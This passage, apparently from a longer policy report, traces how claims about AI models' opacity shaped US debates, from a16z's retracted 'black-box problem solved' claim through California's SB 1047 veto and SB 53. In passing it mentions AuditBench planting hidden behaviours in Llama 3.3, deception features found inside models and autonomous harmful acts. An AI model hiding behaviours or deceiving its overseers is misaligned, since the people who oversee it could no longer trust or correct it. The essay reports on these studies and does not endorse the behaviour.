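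A weaker version of the argument holds without it. Outsiders can test an open model as much as they like, retrain it and study its activations. AuditBench, for instance, could plant hidden behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 because Meta had released the weights. Open models therefore help people find flaws, but finding flaws by experiment is slower and less certain than reading code, and developers can't recall a flawed model after releasing it. The weaker argument is a decent reason not to ban open models, but it isn't much of a reason to think that regulation is unnecessary.

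The rest of Casado's statement didn't depend on whether anyone understands how the models work. He argued that heavy regulation would let a few large companies control AI, that academics need open models because they can't afford to build their own, and that the United States risked losing its lead to China.

### The same claim in two other places

Casado's sentence was a variant of one that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had already used in a letter to President Biden. The firm and others wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", referring to black boxes, and, like Casado, they presented this as a guarantee of the integrity of open-source models. McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, a blog post of 3 November, describes the letter as recent and links it to worries that Biden's new executive order on AI defined its terms so broadly that it could restrict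 open source.

The firm also sent this wording to the UK Parliament, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of human extinction from AI. It went to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was holding an inquiry into large language models.

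| Document | Date | Names attached | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to President Biden | By 3 November 2023 | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Martin Casado, Yann LeCun, John Carmack, Tyler Cowen and others | "have resolved this issue" |
| Evidence to the House of Lords | After the letter, according to If Anyone Builds It | Andreessen Horowitz | "have resolved this issue" |
| Statement to the Senate forum | 6 December 2023 | Martin Casado | "have now solved this problem" |

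The date of the firm's evidence to the Lords is uncertain. The UK Parliament's *Large language models* page gives a deadline of 5 September 2023, so the evidence arrived late if the order of events in *If Anyone Builds It* is correct.

The firm seems to have adapted one text for different governments. Casado wrote that America's benefit from AI depends critically on whether companies within the US develop it. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* makes the same point about the UK in almost the same words. The three documents containing the claim are therefore not independent assessments of the research.

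The names on the letter could still have impressed a reader. LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, is one of the best-known scientists in the field. Carmack is a celebrated programmer with his own AI company, and Cowen is an economist. A presidential staffer who saw LeCun's name had some reason to assume an expert had checked the technical statements.

### The rebuttal and the admissions

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability work, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him calling it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". The state of research in late 2023 supports him.

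According to the same page, Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. He called the claim about black boxes "clearly incorrect" but added that the question didn't matter much to him. Presumably he signed because he agreed with the letter's support for open source. People often sign open letters this way, but it means his signature was no evidence for the technical claim.

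*If Anyone Builds It* is not a neutral source, since Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that Bourgon runs. But the page relies mostly on quotations for this point, and the two admissions came from people on the other side of the argument.

People have disagreed about how the mistake arose. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, partly blamed Anthropic for promoting its interpretability research too enthusiastically. Commenters objected that Anthropic had always said interpretability was far from solved, and that the error was the investors' own. Casper called their points basically fair, but still thought it reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively so that their work would be harder to misuse.

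The readers' argument is stronger. The firm cited no research by Anthropic or anyone else, and even an enthusiastic account of *Towards Monosemanticity* concerned only one layer of artificial neurons. Casper's advice is still sensible, because a legislator is more likely to see a headline about a breakthrough than the paper's list of limitations.

Leading developers have since contradicted what the firm told governments. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 or 2025 that they don't fully understand their models, and Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that finding out how the models work is of overriding importance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that companies were still making such admissions in September 2026.

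Nobody appears to have corrected the official record. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to contact either government about it. In August 2026, the Senate's page of statements from the eighth forum still listed Casado's with no correction noted. A new Senate staffer could read there that the problem is solved and not find out that Casado has changed his mind.

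### Did the claim influence the Senate?

In the documents they published over the next six months, senators were no less concerned about explainability and did not start describing it as something companies could now provide. If they had believed the claim, at least one of these should have changed.

*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023), from the day of the eighth forum, listed four points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree. One was that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, which is close to Casado's general view, but Schumer added the condition that leading developers take a more modular and open approach. He next called for the government to create and enforce guardrails to stop unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom. He also wanted the federal government to support research on alignment, the problem of getting AI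 systems to do what people intend. He didn't say that anyone had solved the black-box problem.

Young discussed the forums in an interview with Casado at an Andreessen Horowitz event. In the interview, Casado's *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (2024), Young said his colleagues had come to accept the need for regulation, but with "a light touch approach". He also thought the forums had helped restrain colleagues who might otherwise have moved aggressively to regulate. This is the best evidence that the forums helped the firm's cause, but Young was speaking to investors, which may have affected what he emphasised.

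Young gave economic and strategic reasons. The United States was ahead in AI, and he wanted it to stay there. He also wanted laws that apply to all technologies alike, with few special rules for AI. He considered a catastrophe unlikely but a real possibility, and recommended studying the risks much better before taking costly action. This "research first" argument assumes that much remains to be understood. Young said of the near future, "We're trying to figure out how systems work." Casado did not challenge the remark, although he had written three months earlier that the industry had solved this problem.

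In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap for AI legislation. It says people have called some AI systems "black boxes", which may raise questions about whether the companies concerned are obeying existing laws. The senators wrote that the opacity of some systems "may be unacceptable" where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. Like the European Commission in 2020, they worried about whether anyone could enforce existing laws.

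The roadmap's recommendations are cautious. The senators encouraged committees to look for gaps in existing law and to make sure regulators can get the information they need to enforce it. If necessary, committees could add case-by-case requirements for transparency, explainability, and testing and evaluation in high-risk uses. The senators also encouraged committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". In June 2023, Schumer had said that Congress needed to require companies to explain their systems' answers.

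Casado's claim does not explain this retreat well. If the industry had solved the problem, companies could comply with an explainability requirement fairly easily, and senators would have had less reason to hesitate. Their hesitation makes more sense if they thought the requirement might be impossible to meet, or if they needed wording that two Democrats and two Republicans could all sign. Young's account suggests that the second reason mattered.

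The senators also endorsed at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI innovation outside defence, and named transparency and explainability among the research priorities. They supported funding for AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and for the new US AI Safety Institute. Their support for explainability research suggests they didn't believe industry had already solved the problem.

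### The House of Lords report

The Lords committee published its report on 2 February 2024. It had much more evidence than the firm's submission, including testimony from Google DeepMind, where Nanda works. According to *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee thought the UK government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted the government to do more to promote the opportunities of AI while dealing with near-term security and societal risks. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules in their own favour.

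Andreessen Horowitz would have welcomed much of this. In his Senate statement, Casado also treats regulatory capture as a major danger and complains that fears of catastrophe distract from more immediate problems. But many other people held these views, and a person can hold both without an opinion on whether researchers can explain a neural network. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the firm's submission influenced the committee, and even weaker evidence that the sentence about black boxes did.

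### Casado's argument a year later

In December 2024, after the firm had spent much of the year campaigning against California's SB 1047, Casado set out his position on regulation again in a *Fortune* article, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (Casado, 2024). He didn't repeat the claim that the industry has solved the black-box problem. His central idea was marginal risk. He argued that existing policies already cover every computer system, and that governments should go beyond them only once they understand what new risks AI adds. Until then, he thought, they should recognise how much good AI could do.

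He had moved from arguing that people understand the models to arguing that they don't yet understand the risks. He used both arguments to oppose new rules, and they are compatible, since the first is about how the models work and the second is about what harm they might do. The later argument is better because it doesn't depend on a false statement about research, and because regulators can waste effort on dangers that a technology hardly changes.

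The definition of marginal risk causes some trouble, however. People often use the term for the extra harm that a new technology makes possible:

marginal risk = risk with the AI model − risk with the tools people already have

Casado defined marginal risk more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. His example was the internet, which made countries more vulnerable to attack the more they relied on it. An AI model that made fraud ten times more common would pose a large marginal risk by the first definition, but it might pose none by Casado's, because fraud is an old crime with laws against it.

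Measuring marginal risk also takes tests. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task. They could give one group the model and a search engine, and another group only the search engine. If the true success rates were 5% and 3%, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few people will run studies of that size unless somebody pays for them or the law requires them. Casado doesn't say in the article who should collect the evidence.

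As evidence that AI is safe, Casado pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effects on security threats. He added that deepfakes had not affected the 2024 presidential election in the way people had feared. These are fair criticisms of particular predictions, but they are less relevant to models that didn't exist yet, which SB 1047 was mainly meant to cover. He also mentioned self-driving cars and systems that diagnose disease, but a car's good safety record is little evidence about a model that can write computer code for anyone who asks.

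That same month, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* that Casado no longer wanted to lead the debate on regulation because, as an investor, he had a bias. But he was still defending open source in August 2025, on the podcast *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), which credits the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with putting open source at the centre of policy.

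His firm also continued to support open models. In July 2026 it signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft, IBM and Meta also backed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The letter ends with a list of what open models can do with the right policies, which still includes "mitigate risk".

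## What part did opacity play in the fight over California's SB 1047?

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Both sides pointed to things people didn't know about AI models, but rarely to how the models work inside. Wiener mainly argued that nobody could tell in advance what the next models would be able to do. Several opponents answered that nobody yet knew how to test for that reliably.

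### Certifying a model before training it

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the bill as it stood in March. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and any model likely to perform as well as those. Its central idea was the "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that other people might make to the model later.

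The hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included a model autonomously causing that much damage through acts that would be crimes if a human committed them. The bill counted a harm only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, which is a test of marginal risk.

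Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make the determination. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. If it couldn't, it could usually still train the model, but it first had to protect the weights from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that specified its tests. After training, it had to run those tests and decide again whether it could make the determination. If it still couldn't, it could release the model only with safeguards, and not at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

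The bill let a company certify the safety of a model that didn't exist yet by comparing it with another model. Suppose a company had tested model A and ruled out every hazardous capability, and was now planning model B, which it expected to score lower than A on every relevant benchmark. Under wording still in the bill in early June, B also qualified for certification, as long as it was no more capable than A in general. The company could then use B to certify a still weaker model C.

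To reason like this, the company needs to forecast that B will be weaker in every respect, but it doesn't need to know how either model works. Developers forecast average performance much better than performance on a particular task. If the company trained B on more biology papers, B could score lower on every benchmark and still be better at some laboratory skill that no benchmark covered. The comparison also didn't help with the models that worried Wiener most, because a model designed to beat all the others can't qualify by being weaker than one of them.

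### Wiener's argument from unpredictability

Wiener explained the threshold in a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff reproduced. He wrote that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be larger than any that existed, and that "without testing it is impossible to rule out" hazardous capabilities. The largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations. He said that average performance is predictably related to the computing power used in training, while performance on any individual task tends to rise "with less predictability". Researchers had described the same pattern in 2022.

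This argument relies on capabilities being unpredictable. It would be just as strong even if researchers could explain every computation in existing models, unless the explanation also let them predict what a larger model would learn. Wiener also included a premise about harm, which arguments from opacity often omit. He said safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities yet, but had found warning signs that substantially larger models might have them.

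His supporters reasoned the same way. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, quoted the independent testing organisation METR as saying it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 could not replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, wrote that nobody, including him, would have predicted forty years earlier how far AI would progress.

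The models in question were not far off. In a letter opposing the bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the time needed to get from 10^25 to 10^26 operations is

t = log(10) / log(4.1) ≈ 1.6 years

Wiener's argument has a gap, however. Even if nobody can rule out a danger without testing, testing may not be enough to rule it out. Most of the serious technical criticism of SB 1047 concerned this gap.

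### Opacity in the committee papers

The Senate staff's 38-page analysis of SB 1047 uses the word "interpretability" once, about the bill rather than AI models. The staff worried that so many of the bill's standards used the word "reasonable" that people would have trouble interpreting them. They also reprinted the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which says that people should know how and why an automated system reached an outcome that affects them, though SB 1047 would not have entitled them to that explanation.

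The staff quoted at length from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They chose a passage on whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, and left out the letter's line about digital minds that even their creators can't understand.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reprints the same passage. It comes closer to discussing opacity in its introduction to generative AI, where the staff wrote that closed models escape collective oversight because their "inner workings cannot be examined by independent experts", whereas researchers can access the code and parameters of open models.

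This is a complaint about secrecy. The staff also mentioned that people can alter open models for nefarious purposes, and they didn't base any of the bill's duties on whether a model is open.

The California Legislature gave its reasons for *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in a short list of findings. In the version that reached Newsom, it warned that future AI could help create weapons of mass destruction if not properly subject to human controls, but the findings don't mention whether anyone understands the models.

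### How an objection to certification led to more testing

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate that the positive safety determination was impossible to make. It argued that developers have to train a model before they can test it, but that SB 1047 required them to make the determination before training. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

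The Senate staff answered that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer only had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. The staff expected that most developers would be unable to make one before training, and the bill let those developers go ahead with precautions. The staff were right about the text, though the bill did prohibit a developer from starting training if doing so would leave an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

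The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, contains a similar misreading. It says developers would have to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. By then the determination had been renamed the "limited duty exemption", and a developer claiming it had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model was safe. The bill specified that this didn't mean "full certainty or practical certainty", and nobody had to claim the exemption.

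By June the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1, and the Assembly committee's staff took a different view of the catch-22. They accepted the Chamber's complaint, quoted it at length, and wrote that having to assess a model "before it exists" put developers in an impossible position. But since the whole bill assumed that models above a certain size are risky, they saw little sense in exempting some of them. The committee's amendments abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

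The Chamber had argued against the bill on the grounds that certifying a model's safety was impossible, and the committee used the same point to remove the only way of avoiding the tests. The committee's reasoning is sound if the tests are meant to catch dangerous models, because a company that can't show its model is harmless has more reason to look for harm.

The Assembly staff also acknowledged uncertainty about the risks. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and they said that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be completely harmless. The amendments therefore let the Frontier Model Division change the computing threshold as evidence came in, starting in 2027. Only the legislature could change the second condition, that training must cost more than $100 million.

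The staff had a more specific worry about fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on new data. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy unless the person modifying it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The staff compared this with leaked figures for GPT-4, which had reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, and with OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The ratio is

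13,000,000,000,000 / 200,000 = 65 million

If the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of tokens, someone could noticeably change a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.5 × 10^18 more. That is about one 20-millionth of the amount at which responsibility would pass to them. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety over such a wide range of changes. A noticeable change isn't necessarily dangerous, but this point from the staff, who supported the bill, was one of the better technical ones in the dispute.

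### The bill as passed

In August the legislature weakened the bill's testing standard. The June version required a developer to identify tests whose results would give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The final version required it to take reasonable care in evaluating whether the model posed such a risk. A developer that tested carefully and still missed something could meet the final standard but might not meet the June one.

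| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; also models fine-tuned on a large scale | The same, with a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning |
| Exemption for safe models | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for the tests | Enough to decide whether the developer could exclude a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
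| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Certificate of compliance before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Who received the developer's reports | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |

The final bill set no numerical passing score for safety. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks and how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Courts usually apply negligence law to a young science this way, by considering what a careful person in the same trade would have done. The drawback is that if every company tests badly, each of them looks normal, though the California Legislature made these considerations relevant rather than conclusive.

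The auditors had to check whether the developer had followed the law, including its own protocol, but they did not have to understand the models. The bill addressed corporate secrecy by requiring the developer to record its tests in enough detail for other people to repeat them, and to publish the protocol with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

The state could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also contained a substantive rule, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so it went further than the process rules that Casper and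 colleagues recommend when science is uncertain.

The Assembly passed this version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August.

### Was the science of testing ready?

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and her party's senior member on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made the fullest case that SB 1047's requirements were premature. In her letter to Wiener of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were significantly underdeveloped. She said developers had no standardised evaluations with which to "confirm with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm. She urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

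Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce repeated the argument in CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024). On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom that the methods for "understanding and mitigating" AI's risks were in their infancy, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They meant understanding the risks, not understanding a model's computations.

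On 19 August, two members of the US House, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), went further in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly. They opposed the bill because AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Less than nine months earlier, Casado had told the US Senate that regulation was unnecessary, partly because the black-box problem was solved.

In a footnote, they also challenged the idea that models acquire capabilities unpredictably. They wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" a prominent claim of emergent capabilities, and cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. To illustrate the paper's argument, suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability q^10. As q rises smoothly from 60% to 80% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from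 0.6% to 11% to 60%. Measuring only completed tasks therefore makes steady progress on the steps look like a sudden jump.

This is a fair criticism of some claims about emergence, but it does little to weaken Wiener's argument. People who worry about weapons care whether a model can help someone complete the whole task, and success at the whole task does jump. To predict that jump, a developer has to test its models on the individual steps. The footnote is therefore more a reason to design tests well than a reason not to require them.

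Lofgren also said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and that nobody had the evaluations needed to find out. These claims don't fit together well, because a lack of evidence is not very reassuring if the evaluations are as poor as she thought.

She and Eshoo made a better suggestion for dealing with weapons, which was to have federal rules control the physical tools people need to make them. Such rules work even if people know little about AI, because someone with expert instructions still needs the equipment and materials. But they wouldn't do much about cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer.

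### What Wiener and the co-sponsors replied

Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He thought the bill suited an early stage of the technology because it demanded so little. Developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to reduce the danger if they found any, but they didn't need a licence or have to follow a rigid list of procedures. He wrote that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all."

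He also disputed the claim that the standards didn't exist. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just published detailed draft guidance on managing the risks of powerful models, and the largest developers had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, added that SB 1047 would not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance. Gandhi argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that such tests must be possible because the companies had already agreed to them in voluntary commitments to the White House.

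Gandhi was right about the guidance by that time. In March, the bill required developers to implement all the applicable guidance, which would have included industry practices that nobody had yet settled. The Assembly removed that requirement in June, before Lofgren criticised it, and developers then only had to consider the guidance.

The voluntary commitments are weaker evidence, because they show that companies can run tests and are willing to say so publicly, but not that the tests work. Gandhi was also unfair to suggest that the House members wanted "perfect information about risk" before anyone acted. Lofgren had asked for standardised evaluations, which is much less.

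Wiener could have put more weight on another reply, that his threshold already depended on the tests being informative. He had defended the threshold that July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), a letter to the two investment firms. He wrote that the models below 10^26 operations had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities, and that current evidence showed they lacked the ability to cause critical harm. Anyone who accepted that these models were safe to leave alone was presumably relying on the same immature tests.

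Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) also wrote to California's leaders on 7 August. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and said they were deeply concerned about severe risks from the next generation of AI if companies developed it without enough care and oversight. Bengio, Hinton and Russell are among the best-known computer scientists in AI, and Lessig is a law professor. Their support is some evidence that a scientist can know how immature the field is and still want a mandate, though it doesn't show that the tests were good enough.

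### What the companies argued

In its 2 August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz didn't repeat its earlier claim that the AI industry had resolved the black-box problem. It objected mainly that the bill would burden startups, expose developers to new liability, discourage open-source models and violate the US Constitution by interfering with commerce between states. It also argued that existing laws prohibit the harms in question, such as making bioweapons.

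In one paragraph the firm did argue that the science was immature. It pointed out that there were no standardised metrics and benchmarks for AI safety, which would make audits hard for both the auditor and the company. The firm's earlier claim that the black-box problem had been solved could still be true, since someone could know how a model works and still lack an agreed way to score its safety. But this argument implies much less knowledge than the firm had claimed to governments in 2023.

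The firm's best point about uncertainty concerned perjury. At that stage, the bill required a senior officer to describe, under penalty of perjury, the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause. The firm argued that lawyers would tell companies to list every imaginable danger, and that the state would learn very little from the lists. Wiener had already replied to part of this in July, when he wrote that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury" because perjury requires a deliberate lie. His reply answers the fear of prison but not the prediction about useless lists, which seems plausible for any technology whose risks are hard to estimate. In the final bill, the officer signs a statement of compliance instead.

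The firm also said it is impractical to know before training whether a model will be covered. This is wrong for the computing power condition, because a developer can estimate the number of operations from its plans, as the EU's rules also assume.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August without arguing about how well people understand or can test models. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, because weapons are a matter of national security and because differing state laws might drive engineers out of California. It quoted Lofgren on companies leaving the state but not on the immaturity of evaluations. Calling evaluations immature would have been awkward for OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in 2023 that internal and external testing before release was vital, and that the company had spent more than six months evaluating,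 testing and improving GPT-4. Wiener said that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Payment Expert (2024). That is nearly right, since OpenAI objected mainly to a state enforcing the safety protocols.

Anthropic, the developer with the best-known interpretability research, gave reasons for regulation that had little to do with interpretability. In July, it called the bill's core aims worthy but did not support the bill as it stood, and proposed a list of substantial changes. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that many of these changes were now in the bill and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It was now much less worried that the bill might hinder innovation in such a fast-moving field. It thought that companies like itself could probably comply, and it based its concern about misuse on work with experts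 in biodefence and cybersecurity.

Other industry groups denied there was a danger to test for. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) calls the harms "entirely theoretical" and points out that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. But the lack of past disasters is weak evidence that future models would be safe.

### Research that neither side used

In May 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill, Anthropic published its research on millions of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. None of the nine main written arguments that followed mentions it: the Assembly committee's analysis, Lofgren's two letters, the letters from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, Wiener's two replies, Gandhi's reply and Newsom's veto message. Someone may have brought it up at a hearing, in the press or in another letter.

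Opponents could have cited interpretability research to argue that understanding was improving fast and that legislators should wait for more. Supporters could have pointed to the features for deception and for security flaws in computer code that researchers had found inside a model. Neither argument would have been strong. A feature for a dangerous pathogen would show that a model represents the pathogen, but not that the model can guide a novice through making it. SB 1047 was about what models could help people do, and in 2024 people tested that by giving tasks to models and their users. The final bill left the choice of tests to developers, so a company could have added a check of the model's internals if it had a useful one.

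The only argument from interpretability in the dispute seems to be in the coalition letter that the R Street Institute published. The signatories wrote that open models had been essential to interpretability and safety research, and that SB 1047 could hold back this research by limiting access to future open models. Their argument assumes that researchers still have a lot to learn about how models work, which is close to the opposite of Casado's argument for open source.

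The concern was reasonable, because the final bill would have kept a company that released its weights responsible for copies that other people modified for less than $10 million. That might have persuaded some companies not to release their weights. However, researchers could have kept using every open model below the threshold, and the most advanced work of 2024 came from a company studying its own closed model.

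### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting first to its threshold. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. This objection has held up fairly well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more capable than any model available in 2024, used roughly a tenth of the computing power required for coverage under SB 1047. A state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum cost would have remained. But a law that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having for the others, and Newsom didn't propose covering the smaller ones.

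He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Germany, France and Italy had made much the same argument against rules for foundation models in 2023. It has the same weakness here, because the danger lies in what the model itself can do.

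Newsom's remaining objection was about evidence. He would accept only a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and said any California law must rest on empirical evidence and science. He said AI was still in its infancy and ways of dealing with catastrophic risk were evolving rapidly. Lofgren welcomed this in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that a framework for AI risk should be based on empirical data.

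Newsom's reasons didn't include how well anyone understands the way models work. He didn't call the models black boxes or say that researchers had made progress in explaining them. The phrase "empirical trajectory analysis" presumably means studying how capabilities have grown to judge where they are going, which is again about predicting what models can do.

Newsom also rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress didn't act. He also didn't want to wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. Wiener had made a similar argument in August, saying that California must get ahead of "foreseeable risks", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill* (2024).

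Wiener and Newsom started from the same uncertainty about future capabilities. Wiener concluded that companies should have to test each new model, while Newsom thought the state needed better evidence before it chose a rule. But SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to keep replicable records of their tests and report the outcome of their assessments to the Attorney General every year. After the veto, California had to rely on what companies chose to disclose, guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and advice from a working group that Newsom convened that month, according to the California State Senate.

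## Why did California's SB 53 rely on disclosure?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. It doesn't specify which tests they must run or require them to hire an outside auditor. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

A group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom reported that the science of testing AI models was immature and that companies withheld a good deal of what they knew about their models. Legislators could require companies to disclose what they knew, even though no law could make the science mature. The experts also wanted outsiders to check the disclosures, but the law left out most of that advice.

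### What the working group concluded

Newsom set up the group in September 2024, the month of the veto, and called it the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill.

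The working group wrote of the "immaturity of the scientific foundations of modern AI" and called current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc". Representative Lofgren had made a similar point when she urged California to put SB 1047 aside, but the working group concluded that the state should adopt policies that produce more evidence. Casper and colleagues make the same argument for process rules.

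According to Bommasani and colleagues, good governance requires an understanding of how companies build the models, what the models can do and how people use them. They didn't list an understanding of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, although they briefly called for a better understanding of the technology in a passage on deceptive behaviour. Leaving this out was sensible in a report about state law, because nobody could have disclosed how the computations produce the outputs, while companies can disclose at least part of what was listed.

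They also thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The state learned this from company reports that California law did not require.

Other information was harder to get. Bommasani and colleagues called the most influential developers "extremely opaque on critical topics". They cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclosed. The developers averaged 47% on risks, 31% on how they reduced those risks and 15% on the effects of their models in use. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had complained that not even a model's creators could understand it, but by 2025 the main complaint in California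 was that the creators did not disclose all they knew.

### Lessons from tobacco, oil and stairs

The working group used historical examples to argue that companies' disclosures need to be checked. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed the uncertainty, and one executive stated that "doubt is our product". Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. The group concluded that governments should draw on companies' expertise but have their claims independently verified, which it called "trust but verify". It added that it wasn't accusing AI companies of having the same motives.

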